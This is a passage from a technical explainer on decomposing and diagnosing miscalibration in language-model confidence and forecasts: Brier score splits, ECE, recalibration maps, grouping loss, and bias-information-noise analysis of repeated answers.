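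A better check for miscalibration is to keep the stated probabilities and simulate the outcomes, so that an event given a 70% probability happens in 70% of the simulations. The model is then calibrated by construction, and the evaluator can check whether the real reliability term is larger than the simulated ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same idea to draw bands on their calibration plots.

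### Expected calibration error against the reliability term

Expected calibration error uses the same groups as the reliability term but takes the absolute gap instead of the squared one:

ECE = Σ wₖ|pₖ − fₖ|

ECE is easier to interpret than the reliability term, because an ECE of 0.10 means that the stated probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average. But it doesn't distinguish widespread errors from concentrated ones. A model that is ten points off on every question has an ECE of 0.10 and a reliability term of 0.01. A model that is exactly right on 80% of questions and 50 points off on the rest has the same ECE, but a reliability term of 0.05. An overseer would worry much more about the second model. The reliability term makes small, widespread errors easy to overlook, since a five-point error on every question adds only 0.0025. Neither measure distinguishes overconfidence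 from underconfidence.

Chance also inflates ECE, and the effect looks worse. With 200 questions and ten groups, the perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.09.

Neither ECE nor the reliability term measures sorting, but the reliability term belongs to an identity that includes resolution, which does. People often report only ECE and accuracy, and this can mislead. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, replaced an image classifier's confidence in every answer with one constant, the classifier's accuracy on separate images. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002 and accuracy stayed at 85%, so the classifier appeared to have improved. But its Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275, because the confidence no longer distinguished one image from another.

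This has misled researchers. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a correction method that an earlier study had ranked best on calibration error. On one set of images, the method cut miscalibration by more than 90%, but it also removed most of the resolution, and accuracy fell from 78% to 48%.

Language models show a milder version. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared two signals of whether small Qwen models had answered correctly. One was the confidence the model stated, converted to a calibrated probability. The other was how far ten sampled answers agreed. On the same 842 questions:

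| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Anyone choosing by ECE would pick stated confidence, which is the worse signal. It stayed near the base rate, so it was rarely far off but not very informative. Comparing the signals on the same questions also mattered. When Ghosh and colleagues instead pooled all the data available for each signal, so that each was tested on different questions, the gap in ECE was too small to distinguish from chance.

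### Mixing subjects with different base rates

Those 842 questions come from ten combinations of model and task, and some of the resolution may only reflect that some combinations were easier than others. The earlier model that stated 80% on one topic and 20% on another got its resolution of 0.09 just by stating each topic's base rate. The difference between topics also raises its AUROC, which is 0.80 overall but only 0.5 within either topic. If the 80% and 20% were the model's confidence in its own answers, they would help someone decide which topic to check, but not which answers within it.

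Pooling can also hide miscalibration. If events given 70% happen 90% of the time in one subject and 50% in another, the pooled frequency is 70% and the reliability term is 0, even though it is 0.04 within each subject. Splitting the score into its parts within each subject and then averaging them fixes both problems, if each subject has enough questions.

For event probabilities, resolution also depends on how the questions are worded. If someone rewrites the questions on the 20% topic to ask whether each event will *fail* to happen, the model that knows both base rates should state 80% for every question. Its Brier score is still 0.16, but its resolution falls from 0.09 to 0.

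Merkle and Hartman had this problem in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, where the choice of which outcome counted as "yes" was arbitrary. They reorder each question's outcomes at random, split the score, and average over many repetitions. They also weight the daily forecasts so that each question counts equally, however long it stayed open. Their method makes the terms independent of the wording, but it does not remove the credit for knowing a topic's base rate. In the two-topic example, it would again give a resolution of about 0.09, so the evaluator still needs the separate splits.

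### When the model is always sure

Some models state nearly the same confidence every time. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited Apple's small on-device language model, which developers can use in their apps. On 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and its ECE was 0.701. Its AUROC was 0.471 (95% interval 0.456 to 0.485), so its confidence was slightly worse than chance for finding errors.

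The ECE is less informative than it looks because, when confidence barely varies, it is roughly confidence minus accuracy. Here that implies an accuracy of about 29%. A model that gave 98.8% confidence every time and was right 80% of the time would have an ECE of 0.19, even though it overstated its confidence in the same way. Pandey and colleagues call the large ECE "partly mechanical" and rely on AUROC instead. Their grader also required answers to match the reference text, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong and inflated the ECE further.

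Resolution is hard to interpret for the same reason. With ten equal-width groups, almost every answer would fall in the top one, so resolution would be nearly 0 even if answers given 99% were right more often than answers given 95%. AUROC uses the ungrouped probabilities, so it would reflect that difference, but here it showed no useful one.

The model's behaviour may still have contained information about its errors. On a separate set of trivia questions, agreement between five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.749, versus 0.529 for stated confidence. Splitting the stated numbers could not have revealed the information in that agreement.

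### What to report

A published split should include:

- the number of questions, the number of answers to each, and whether anyone had used those questions for tuning
- how the evaluator grouped the answers, and whether another grouping changes the result
- the Brier score of the original probabilities, and any gap between it and the sum of the terms
- all three terms, with the correction for chance and intervals from resampling whole questions
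- the reliability term that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same questions
- the base rate and the terms for each subject
- AUROC and a count of how often the model stated each value
- for comparisons, the difference between models on the questions they all answered, and how many questions that left out

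## Testing what recalibration can repair

The reliability term estimates how much a model's loss would fall if each group of questions had the right probability, but the evaluator takes those probabilities from the same questions. A recalibration test checks whether the improvement holds on other questions. The evaluator learns a correction from half of the questions, applies it to the other half, and measures how much of the loss it removes. If a mapping fault caused the loss, the correction should remove most of the avoidable part.

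### Running the test

1. Split the questions at random into two halves, keeping related questions together.
2. On the first half, fit a map from each stated probability to how often such events happened.
3. Apply the map to the stated probabilities in the second half without refitting it.
4. Score the second half three times: with the original probabilities, with the mapped ones, and with the first half's base rate on every question.
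5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the results.

When computing intervals, the evaluator refits the recalibration map in each resample, as Igoe and colleagues do, so that the intervals include the uncertainty in the map.

For Model A, the map turns 95% into about 75% and 5% into about 25%, and the Brier score falls from 0.2275 to 0.1875. The probabilities from Models B and C already match the observed frequencies, so their scores stay at 0.2275. In practice, all three scores would be up to 0.001 higher, because 250 answers per group give only an estimate of each frequency.

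The test needs few labelled answers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated the confidence of small models on maths problems and removed much of the error with only 50 labelled examples. Easier problems needed more examples, because a small sample of them contains few confident mistakes to learn from.

### Three common maps

The first two maps work on log odds. Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ turns log odds back into a probability.

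- Temperature scaling: new probability = σ(logit(p)/T). A T above 1 pulls everything towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes everything away from it.
- Platt scaling: new probability = σ(a × logit(p) + b). The slope a does the work of the temperature, and the offset b moves all the probabilities up or down.
- Isotonic regression: the best-fitting staircase that never goes down, which is also the curve that CORP fits.

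Temperature scaling alone can correct Model A. The log odds of 95% are 2.94 and those of 75% are 1.10, so dividing the model's log odds by a temperature of 2.68 corrects both of its groups.

Temperature scaling can't move a probability across 50%, however. The deals given 0.99 closed 90% of the time, and those given 0.80 closed half the time. Only an infinite T would lower 0.80 to 0.50, and it would also lower 0.99 to 0.50. Platt scaling with a = 0.68 and b = −0.95 corrects both.

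The choice of recalibration method matters a lot for models that are always confident. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, fitting each recalibration map on 200 questions and testing it on the rest. Gemma 3 1B answered only 25.5% of one set correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced that error to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature hit the upper limit of the search range. An evaluator who tried only temperature scaling on Gemma would conclude that recalibration could not remove more than a third of its calibration error, although Platt scaling removed nearly all of it.

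*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.2 3B on a set of factual questions, using half of the answers for fitting and half for testing. The error fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling, 0.075 with isotonic regression and 0.008 with Platt scaling. Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling but left more error, so a more flexible map isn't always better.

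### Reading the result

A simple map removed almost all of Gemma 3 1B's calibration error, but that doesn't show a mapping fault. The model's AUROC was 0.516, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The map must have replaced nearly every confidence with a value close to the model's accuracy, about 25%. A mapping fault requires a judgement that does separate the cases, so the test also scores the base rate. The mapped probabilities have to beat that score clearly before the result points to a mapping fault.

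Larger models do not necessarily pass this check either. In Shen's study, every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00, so calibration improved with size mainly because accuracy rose towards a confidence level that hardly changed. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the same questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509.

Igoe and colleagues ran the test on event probabilities, using their biological hypotheses. Platt scaling cut the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without special training, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three models with such training. Most of the first four models' disadvantage therefore came from the numbers they attached to their judgements. Recalibration did not remove all of it, since Claude Opus 5 still scored 0.200 afterwards, against 0.171 for the best of the specially trained models.

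The evaluator has to fit the map to the model under test. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that its forecasts improved when a map pushed them towards 0 and 1, which suggests that they had been too cautious. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a similar correction on a different system, using a fixed slope of √3 from earlier work, which turns 70% into 81%. The Brier score got worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This result shows that the second system did not have the fault that this slope corrects, but it could still have had another mapping fault.

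### What the available facts would have supported

Models B and C both fail to improve, and Murphy's split can't say how much better either could have done. A finer identity from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach compares the stated probabilities with the best ones that a given set of facts supports. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, restate it for any proper scoring rule. For the Brier score:

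Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

S is the stated probability, C is how often events with that stated probability happen, and Q is the correct probability given all the available facts. The first term is miscalibration, the same quantity as Murphy's reliability. The second is information loss, which most papers call grouping loss. The third is the uncertainty that remains given all those facts.

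Suppose the full case file supports 75% on half of the 1,000 questions and 25% on the other half. Model A sorts the questions exactly this way, so it has no information loss. Model B's 65% group mixes 400 questions where the file supports 75% with 100 where it supports 25%. Of these, 300 and 25 come true, which makes 325 out of 500, or 65%. Its information loss in that group is:

0.8 × (0.65 − 0.75)² + 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.25)² = 0.008 + 0.032 = 0.04

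The lower group mirrors the upper one. All three models lose 0.1875 to uncertainty that the file doesn't resolve. Model A also loses 0.04 to miscalibration, while B and C lose 0.04 to information loss. A recalibration map can recover only the loss from miscalibration, because it gives every question in the 65% group the same new number.

The identity again follows from the law of total variance. C is the average of Q among questions with the same stated probability, so C(1 − C) equals the average of Q(1 − Q) plus the variance of Q around C. In the 65% group, this gives 0.2275 = 0.1875 + 0.04. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) gives a short general proof and repeats Kull and Flach's advice to train a new model to reduce information loss.

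"Available" can mean available to the evaluator or available to the model, and the choice matters. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also give a version with four terms, which separates facts the model had from facts it lacked:

| Model | Miscalibration | Lost from facts the model had | Lost for want of other facts | Left open by the full file | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |
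| B | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |

This puts B and C in different columns, but only because the example specifies what each file supports. Nobody can fill in the middle columns from stated probabilities and outcomes alone.

The columns still do not match the three faults one to one. Information loss includes cases where a model judged the probabilities well but then rounded away the differences between them. The model that stated 75% for events that happened 90% of the time and also for events that happened 60% of the time loses 0.0225 in this way. Miscalibration, in turn, can come from bad inference.

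### Estimating information loss

For real questions the correct probabilities are unknown. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2023), in *Beyond Calibration: Estimating the Grouping Loss of Modern Neural Networks*, get around this by looking for subgroups that share a stated probability but have different outcomes:

1. Group the answers by stated probability.
2. On half of the data, train a decision tree to split each group into regions with different outcome rates. The tree can use any features of the question, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the network's internal representation.
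3. On the other half, compute how often the event happened in each region.
4. Take the weighted variance of these frequencies around the frequency of the whole group.
5. Subtract the part that chance would produce, and the part that comes from grouping slightly different stated probabilities together.

The result is a lower bound because the tree misses any differences inside a region. Suppose the tree divides Model B's 65% group into two equal regions where 70% and 60% of the events happened. The estimate is then 0.05² = 0.0025, a sixteenth of the true 0.04. With 250 held-out questions in each region, chance would add about 0.0005 to the estimate before the correction.

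A large estimate is therefore evidence of information loss, but a small one may mean either that the model used its facts well or that the tree had the wrong features or too little data. In simulations with known probabilities, the bound came close to the true loss when the tree could make enough regions. But Perez-Lebel and colleagues have no matching upper bound, so they can't certify that a model has no information loss. They found substantial loss in image classifiers on unusual pictures such as paintings and tattoos, and recalibration did not remove it. In a language model that sorted questions by topic, they found such loss only on topics it had not trained on.

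In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to models that generate answers. They asked Mistral 7B for people's birth years and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. The overall calibration curve was close to perfect. When they split the people by nationality, confidence was about right for Americans and French people but badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated information loss was still only about 2% of the Brier score. An average over thousands of questions can hide errors that are serious for anyone asking about the affected groups.

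Chen and colleagues then fitted a separate map for each subgroup, which improved both the Brier score and the estimated information loss. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) similarly adjusts event probabilities with a shared Platt map plus a separate offset for each of nine question sources. These repairs are sensible, but a map that uses the subgroup adds information that the stated probability didn't contain, so the improvement no longer measures a mapping fault alone.

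### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC depends only on how the probabilities rank the cases, so recalibration that keeps the cases in the same order can't change it. Nor can it change which sets of answers a cut-off can select. If recalibration turns 90% into 70%, accepting answers above 70% afterwards selects the same answers as accepting those above 90% did before.

Ties are the exception, because isotonic regression gives neighbouring probabilities the same value. In Shen's study, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. This usually discards some useful order, but it can appear to improve the order on the answers used for fitting. For example, fitting isotonic regression to the eight invented forecasts used earlier to illustrate CORP raises their AUROC from 0.69 to 0.81, because it turns pairs in the wrong order into ties, which count as half right.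 There is no reason to expect the same gain on new questions.

Platt scaling reverses the order of a model's confidences if the fitted slope is negative, which is rare but does happen. Ma and colleagues asked models to check their own answers and used the probability they assigned to "True" as the confidence. For one model, which solved 94% of the problems in a set, the fitted slope was −0.30. The slope was probably noise because there were so few wrong answers to fit, but anyone using the rescaled confidences would have trusted the wrong answers more.

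If AUROC rises clearly on held-out questions, the correction probably did more than rescale the model's probabilities. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports a calibrator that lowered the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.125 and raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. An order-preserving map of the original forecasts could not have produced the AUROC gain.

The order in which a model ranks its answers by confidence matters most when it answers some questions and leaves the rest to someone else (selective classification). In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare such a model with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. They attribute the gap to five sources: noise in the outcomes, a model too weak for the task, ranking error, chance in a finite sample, and practical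 problems such as a change in the data.

Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting less reliable answers in place of more reliable ones. Suppose half of a model's 1,000 answers are each 90% likely to be right and the other half are each 50% likely to be right. Keeping the best 500 would give 90% accuracy. If we instead choose 500 by the model's confidence and get 300 from the better half and 200 from the worse half, accuracy is 74%, so the ranking error is 0.16. Recalibration would make the stated confidence in those 500 answers more accurate but would not change which answers are chosen.

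Rabanser and Papernot tested this on image classifiers and, in a smaller experiment, on Gemma 3 4B with two sets of multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error but left the gap essentially unchanged. Combining five separately fine-tuned copies of Gemma reduced both. They note an exception when temperature scaling acts on a model's internal scores for three or more options. It can then occasionally swap two answers in the confidence ranking, because the top option's probability also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. This can't happen with a single stated probability.

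Recalibration also fails to restore a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar material. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes an external tool that estimates whether a model's answer is right. Recalibrating the tool on about 100 labelled answers cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050. On subjects absent from the tool's training, recalibration fixed the calibration but not the lower AUROC.

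### When a map hides faulty inference

A model can pass every part of the recalibration test and still be reasoning badly. Suppose 10% of the events in a set of questions happen, and the prompt mentions this. A warning signal appears in 80% of the cases where the event happens and in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. Out of 1,000 cases:

- 100 events happen, and 80 of them have the signal.
- 900 events don't happen, and 90 of them have the signal.

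The event happens in 80 of the 170 cases with the signal (47%) and in 20 of the 830 cases without it (2%).

A model that ignores the base rate compares only the 80% chance of a signal when the event occurs with the 10% chance when it doesn't. It states 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 89% after a signal and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9) = 18% without one. Its Brier score is 0.112, worse than the 0.09 it would get by stating the 10% base rate every time. The evaluator uses half the cases to fit a map that turns 89% into 47% and 18% into 2%, and the score on the other half falls to 0.062. The error looks like a mapping fault, because the model sorts the cases as well as the signal allows and its corrected probabilities easily beat the base rate.

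Now the base rate moves to 50%, and the signal works as before. The model still ignores the base rate, but at even odds that does no harm, so 89% and 18% are exactly right. The map goes on turning them into 47% and 2%:

| Probabilities | Brier score at a 10% base rate | Brier score at a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| As the model states them | 0.112 | 0.126 |
| After the map | 0.062 | 0.219 |

The Platt version of this map has a slope of 1 and an offset of −2.2, which is the log odds of 10%. The map added the base rate that the model had left out, and it kept adding the old base rate after the actual rate had changed.

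The best models now have little trouble with textbook problems like this one. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, also found that two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performed close to humans on a base-rate task. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), modern models that answered without reasoning often picked the most likely explanation but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning on, they came close to the correct probabilities. The risk of error is greater when a model answers quickly or when the base rate isn't stated as clearly as it would be in a textbook.

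For stated confidence, the base rate is the model's accuracy, so a change in question difficulty can cause the same problem. Ma and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 82% of one set of maths problems and 35% of a harder set. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the words in its answers. An isotonic map fitted on the harder set raised the calibration error on the easier set by 0.189, more than doubling the uncorrected error. A map fitted on the easier set helped on the harder one, because the model was overconfident on both sets and any reduction in confidence was an improvement there. Shen found that Qwen 2.5 7B needed a temperature of 0.97, almost no correction, on school science questions, but 8.94 on questions designed around popular misconceptions.

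An evaluator can look for this problem by fitting the map separately on groups of questions with different base rates. If the model merely attaches the wrong numbers to sound judgements, roughly the same map should work for every group. If it ignores base rates, the slope should stay the same while the offset changes with the log odds of each group's base rate. In this example, the offset would move from −2.2 to 0. The separate offsets in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* would allow this comparison across sources. A changing offset is not enough to identify the cause, because a model that was never told the base rates would produce the same pattern. The evaluator can check whether the fault is missing knowledge by putting the base rate in the prompt.

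## Separating bias, information and noise with repeated answers

A recalibration map gives every 70% forecast the same new value, even if the model would have stated 55% for one of those questions on another attempt. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different probabilities. An evaluator needs several answers to the same question to measure this variation, but doesn't need to know the outcome.

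### Averaging as a test for noise

Suppose a model's answers vary around the correct probability with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their errors are independent. This noise adds its variance, 0.1² = 0.01, to the expected Brier score. For an event with a correct probability of 70%, it raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.22. Averaging five answers divides the variance by five, so the noise adds only 0.002.

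A related identity holds for any set of answers to one question:

average Brier score of the answers = Brier score of their mean + variance of the answers around their mean

If the answers are 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.095. The mean answer, 70%, scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.005 is the variance of the answers. The mean can never score worse than the average single answer, so only the size of the improvement is informative.

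*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* points out that the guarantee does not cover averaging log odds. Suppose two answers are 50% and 99%, and the event does not happen. The average of their Brier scores is 0.615. Averaging the probabilities gives 74.5%, which scores 0.555, but averaging the log odds gives 91%, which scores 0.83.

To run the test, an evaluator can:

1. Fix the prompt, including any search results, and ask each question at least five times in separate sessions.
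2. Compute the variance of the answers to each question, dividing by one less than the number of answers, and average it across questions. This estimates what the scatter adds to a single answer's Brier score.
3. Score the single answers and the means once the outcomes are known. Most of the loss that remains in the means needs another explanation.

In *AIA Forecaster*, the Brier score fell from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140 for the mean of ten. Averaging ten independent answers removes nine-tenths of the noise, so this drop implies a standard deviation of about 0.07 between runs. The score of the GPT-5.1 forecaster in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* fell further with ten runs, from 0.1517 to 0.1417, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.1. Variation between runs can be small compared with the differences between questions. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three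 forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance was between survey responses.

Holding the search results fixed across runs matters because runs that search separately may find different facts. Suppose two runs start from even odds and each finds a different, independent clue that makes yes three times as likely as no, so both give 75%. Together the clues imply odds of nine to one, or 90%, but the average of the two runs is still 75%. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, argue that such differences in information often matter more than measurement noise when people forecast. *AIA Forecaster* did slightly better than the plain average, scoring 0.1125, when a supervising model searched for evidence to settle disagreements between runs.

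*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a model's scores into a part between questions and a part between answers to the same question. Repeating questions reduces only the second part, so it doesn't replace asking more questions.

### The bias-information-noise model

Noise can be scatter between runs, but it can also be a model's reaction to something irrelevant in the prompt, even if the model reacts the same way every time. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) proposed a statistical model that covers both kinds, to find out why some people did better than others in a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

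They illustrate its parts with the chance of two heads in two tosses of a fair coin. The expected Brier scores follow from the odds:

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Has information: sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Has a bias: believes heads comes up 60% of the time | 36% | 0.1996 |
| Has noise: sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

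The unrelated toss makes the forecasts vary as much as the real toss does, but that variation has nothing to do with the outcome. If a prompt contained the unrelated toss, a model might give the same wrong answer on every attempt, and averaging the answers wouldn't help.

For real questions, Satopää and colleagues imagine that each event has a hidden total, Z*, which adds up everything that bears on the outcome. The event happens if Z* is above 0. The forecaster works from an estimate of that total, Z. Both follow normal distributions, and Z* has a variance of 1 and a mean that produces the right base rate. Three parameters describe the forecaster:

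- Bias, μ, is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*. A positive value means that the forecaster tends to overestimate.
- Information, γ, is the covariance of Z and Z*. It runs from 0, for no information, to 1, for complete information.
- Noise, δ, is the variance of Z minus γ, which is the variation left over once the covariance with Z* is removed.

Satopää and colleagues assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, so they take Z at face value:

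stated probability = Φ(Z/√(1 − γ))

Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Suppose the base rate is 50%, γ is 0.36 and Z is 0.8. The forecaster states Φ(1), or 84%, which is correct if there is no bias or noise. A bias of 0.2 raises Z to 1.0 and the stated probability to 89%. If there is no bias but δ is also 0.36, half of the variation in Z is irrelevant, and the correct probability is 67%. A forecaster who still states 84% is overconfident, so noise can cause a consistent error in calibration.

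Estimating the parameters requires assuming that forecasters are unaware of their noise. A forecaster who allowed for the noise would state 67%, and their forecasts would be identical to those of someone with less information (γ²/(γ + δ) = 0.18) and no noise. Models B and C would likewise get the same information estimate because their forecasts are identical.

Fitting the model requires outcomes and forecasts for many questions, usually from two groups of forecasters. A Bayesian procedure starts with all parameter values equally likely and finds which ones best explain the data. Extra parameters allow forecasts of the same event to resemble one another through shared information or shared noise. Satopää and colleagues provide an R package, BINtools, for fitting the model. In their simulations, 100 questions were enough for reasonably accurate estimates.

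The last step turns differences between the groups into changes in the expected Brier score. The evaluator switches one parameter at a time from the first group's value to the second's. The effect of each switch depends on the order, so the evaluator averages it over all six possible orders. For example, suppose the first group has no information and so much noise that it states 0% or 100% at random, for a score of 0.5, while the second group is perfect. Removing the noise first lowers the score to 0.25, and adding information then lowers it to 0. Adding information first leaves the score at 0.5, and removing the noise then lowers it to 0. On average, noise accounts for 0.375 of the 0.5 improvement and information for 0.125.

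### Which faults the parts can indicate

Murphy's terms come directly from the answers and outcomes, while these parameters depend on the assumed distributions. The two approaches overlap as follows:

| Part | Effect on Murphy's terms | Possible faults |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Worsens reliability by making probabilities too high or too low overall | Mapping fault, or an ignored or missing base rate |
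| Low information | Lowers resolution | Missing knowledge or faulty inference |
| Noise | Worsens reliability, often through overconfidence, and can lower resolution | Erratic inference, erratic mapping or constant exaggeration |

The mean of Z* corresponds to outcome variance. It sets the base rate and does not vary between forecasters answering the same questions.

None of the three parts identifies a single fault, and "noise" is particularly easy to misread. Suppose Model A gives the same answer, either 95% or 5%, every time a question is repeated. Its answers have no scatter, so averaging them changes nothing. Its exaggeration would still count as noise in the fitted model, because Satopää and colleagues reserve "bias" for errors that push probabilities up or down overall. If a model always counts a repeated clue three times, that faulty inference also counts as noise, because it makes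 the model's forecasts vary more than the evidence justifies.

Human forecasters may show a similar effect. The tournament's training in probabilistic reasoning warned people about errors such as neglecting base rates. Satopää and colleagues estimate that, for people working alone, the training cut the Brier score by 6.2% through less noise and only 0.8% through less bias.

If repeated answers scatter and averaging them improves the score a lot, random variation is a large part of the problem. If the answers are steady but the estimated noise is high, the evaluator can try recalibration. A large improvement suggests that the model consistently exaggerates, while a small one suggests that it keeps responding to irrelevant material.

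To test whether scatter arises when the model states its confidence, an evaluator can keep the answer fixed and ask only for the confidence again. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) did this with different prompts. Between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8 because of the prompt alone. Anyone using that threshold to decide which answers to check would have checked different ones depending on which prompt was used.

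### One model trained under five scoring rules

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used bias, information and noise to compare ways of training a forecaster. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, with relevant articles summarised in the prompt. Each version's reward came from a different proper scoring rule: the logarithmic, Brier or spherical score, or one of two "beta" scores. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

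They then asked every version 965 new questions, five times each. The last three columns estimate how much each part reduced the untrained model's Brier score, so a negative figure means that the part got worse:

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | – | – | – |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 5.75% | 3.70% | 0.44% |
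| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 6.06% | 1.29% | 2.60% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 6.63% | 1.90% | 0.36% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 6.35% | 2.16% | −0.38% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 3.73% | 3.68% | −1.57% |

The Brier and logarithmic rewards produced almost the same Brier score and the same estimated total improvement, about 10%. The Brier reward increased information more, while the logarithmic reward reduced noise more. Someone who can average many answers might prefer the Brier reward, but someone who acts on a single answer has more reason to want low noise.

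Bias was the largest part for every version. After training, the models stated low probabilities much more often, which suited a set of questions where only 28.5% resolved yes. A simple recalibration map might have achieved some of this without training, but Turtel and colleagues did not test one.

The repeated answers allow a partial check on the noise estimates. Taking the median of five answers improved the untrained model's Brier score by 0.0073 and the trained versions' scores by 0.0026 to 0.0038. The logarithmic version gained the least, which is consistent with its low estimated noise. But the spherical and Beta(8,8) versions also gained less than the untrained model, even though their estimated noise is higher. This may be because their remaining noise repeats from answer to answer, or because probabilities near 0 have less room to vary, which reduces the scatter in the stated numbers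 but not necessarily in Z.

Another possible explanation for the information estimates is that longer reasoning may have helped some versions get more out of the articles. The two versions with the largest information gains also wrote the longest answers, averaging 1,089 tokens for Brier and 2,692 for Beta(8,8), compared with 454 for the logarithmic version. It is unclear whether the scoring rule would have produced these gains at equal length.

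Most of the results come from a single training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues trained the Brier and logarithmic versions three times each, the logarithmic reward had the slightly better average Brier score, at 0.1651 versus 0.1662, and the average AUROC was 0.7395 for both. Under the fitted statistical model, the Brier versions still had more information and more noise, with a probability above 99.9% for each. This is compatible with equal AUROC because extra noise can worsen the ranking that extra information improves. But those probabilities hold only if the statistical model is right, and the experiment covers only one base model and one set of questions. It is better evidence that models with equal scores can make different errors than that a particular reward causes a particular mix of errors.

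### Errors that every answer shares

Averaging works less well when the answers make the same mistake. If the errors in any two answers to a question have a correlation of r, the variance of the mean of K answers is:

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/K)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, averaging five answers reduces the error variance from 0.01 to 0.006, compared with 0.002 if the errors were independent. With the same correlation, averaging a thousand answers would still leave about 0.005. The scatter between answers would also reflect only half of the error variance, because the other half comes from error that all the answers share.

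Models often repeat the same mistake when they answer a factual question more than once. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* generated three more answers to each question. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected sets of 50 answers from the older GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though the participants wrote their own prompts.

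Separate sessions do not prevent this. As *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) explains, a model may have a stable tendency to give one wrong answer to a question, so most runs will reach it even if no run influences another. A false memory or a repeated error in inference could cause that tendency.

Changing irrelevant details of the prompt can expose some shared errors. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from their positions. For event forecasts, an evaluator can reorder the documents, reword the question or ask for the probability that the event will not happen. If the probabilities vary more than they do with a fixed prompt, the extra variation measures noise that repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal. An error that remains after all these changes may come from a fact the model lacks or an inference it makes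 every time.

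## Telling missing knowledge from faulty inference

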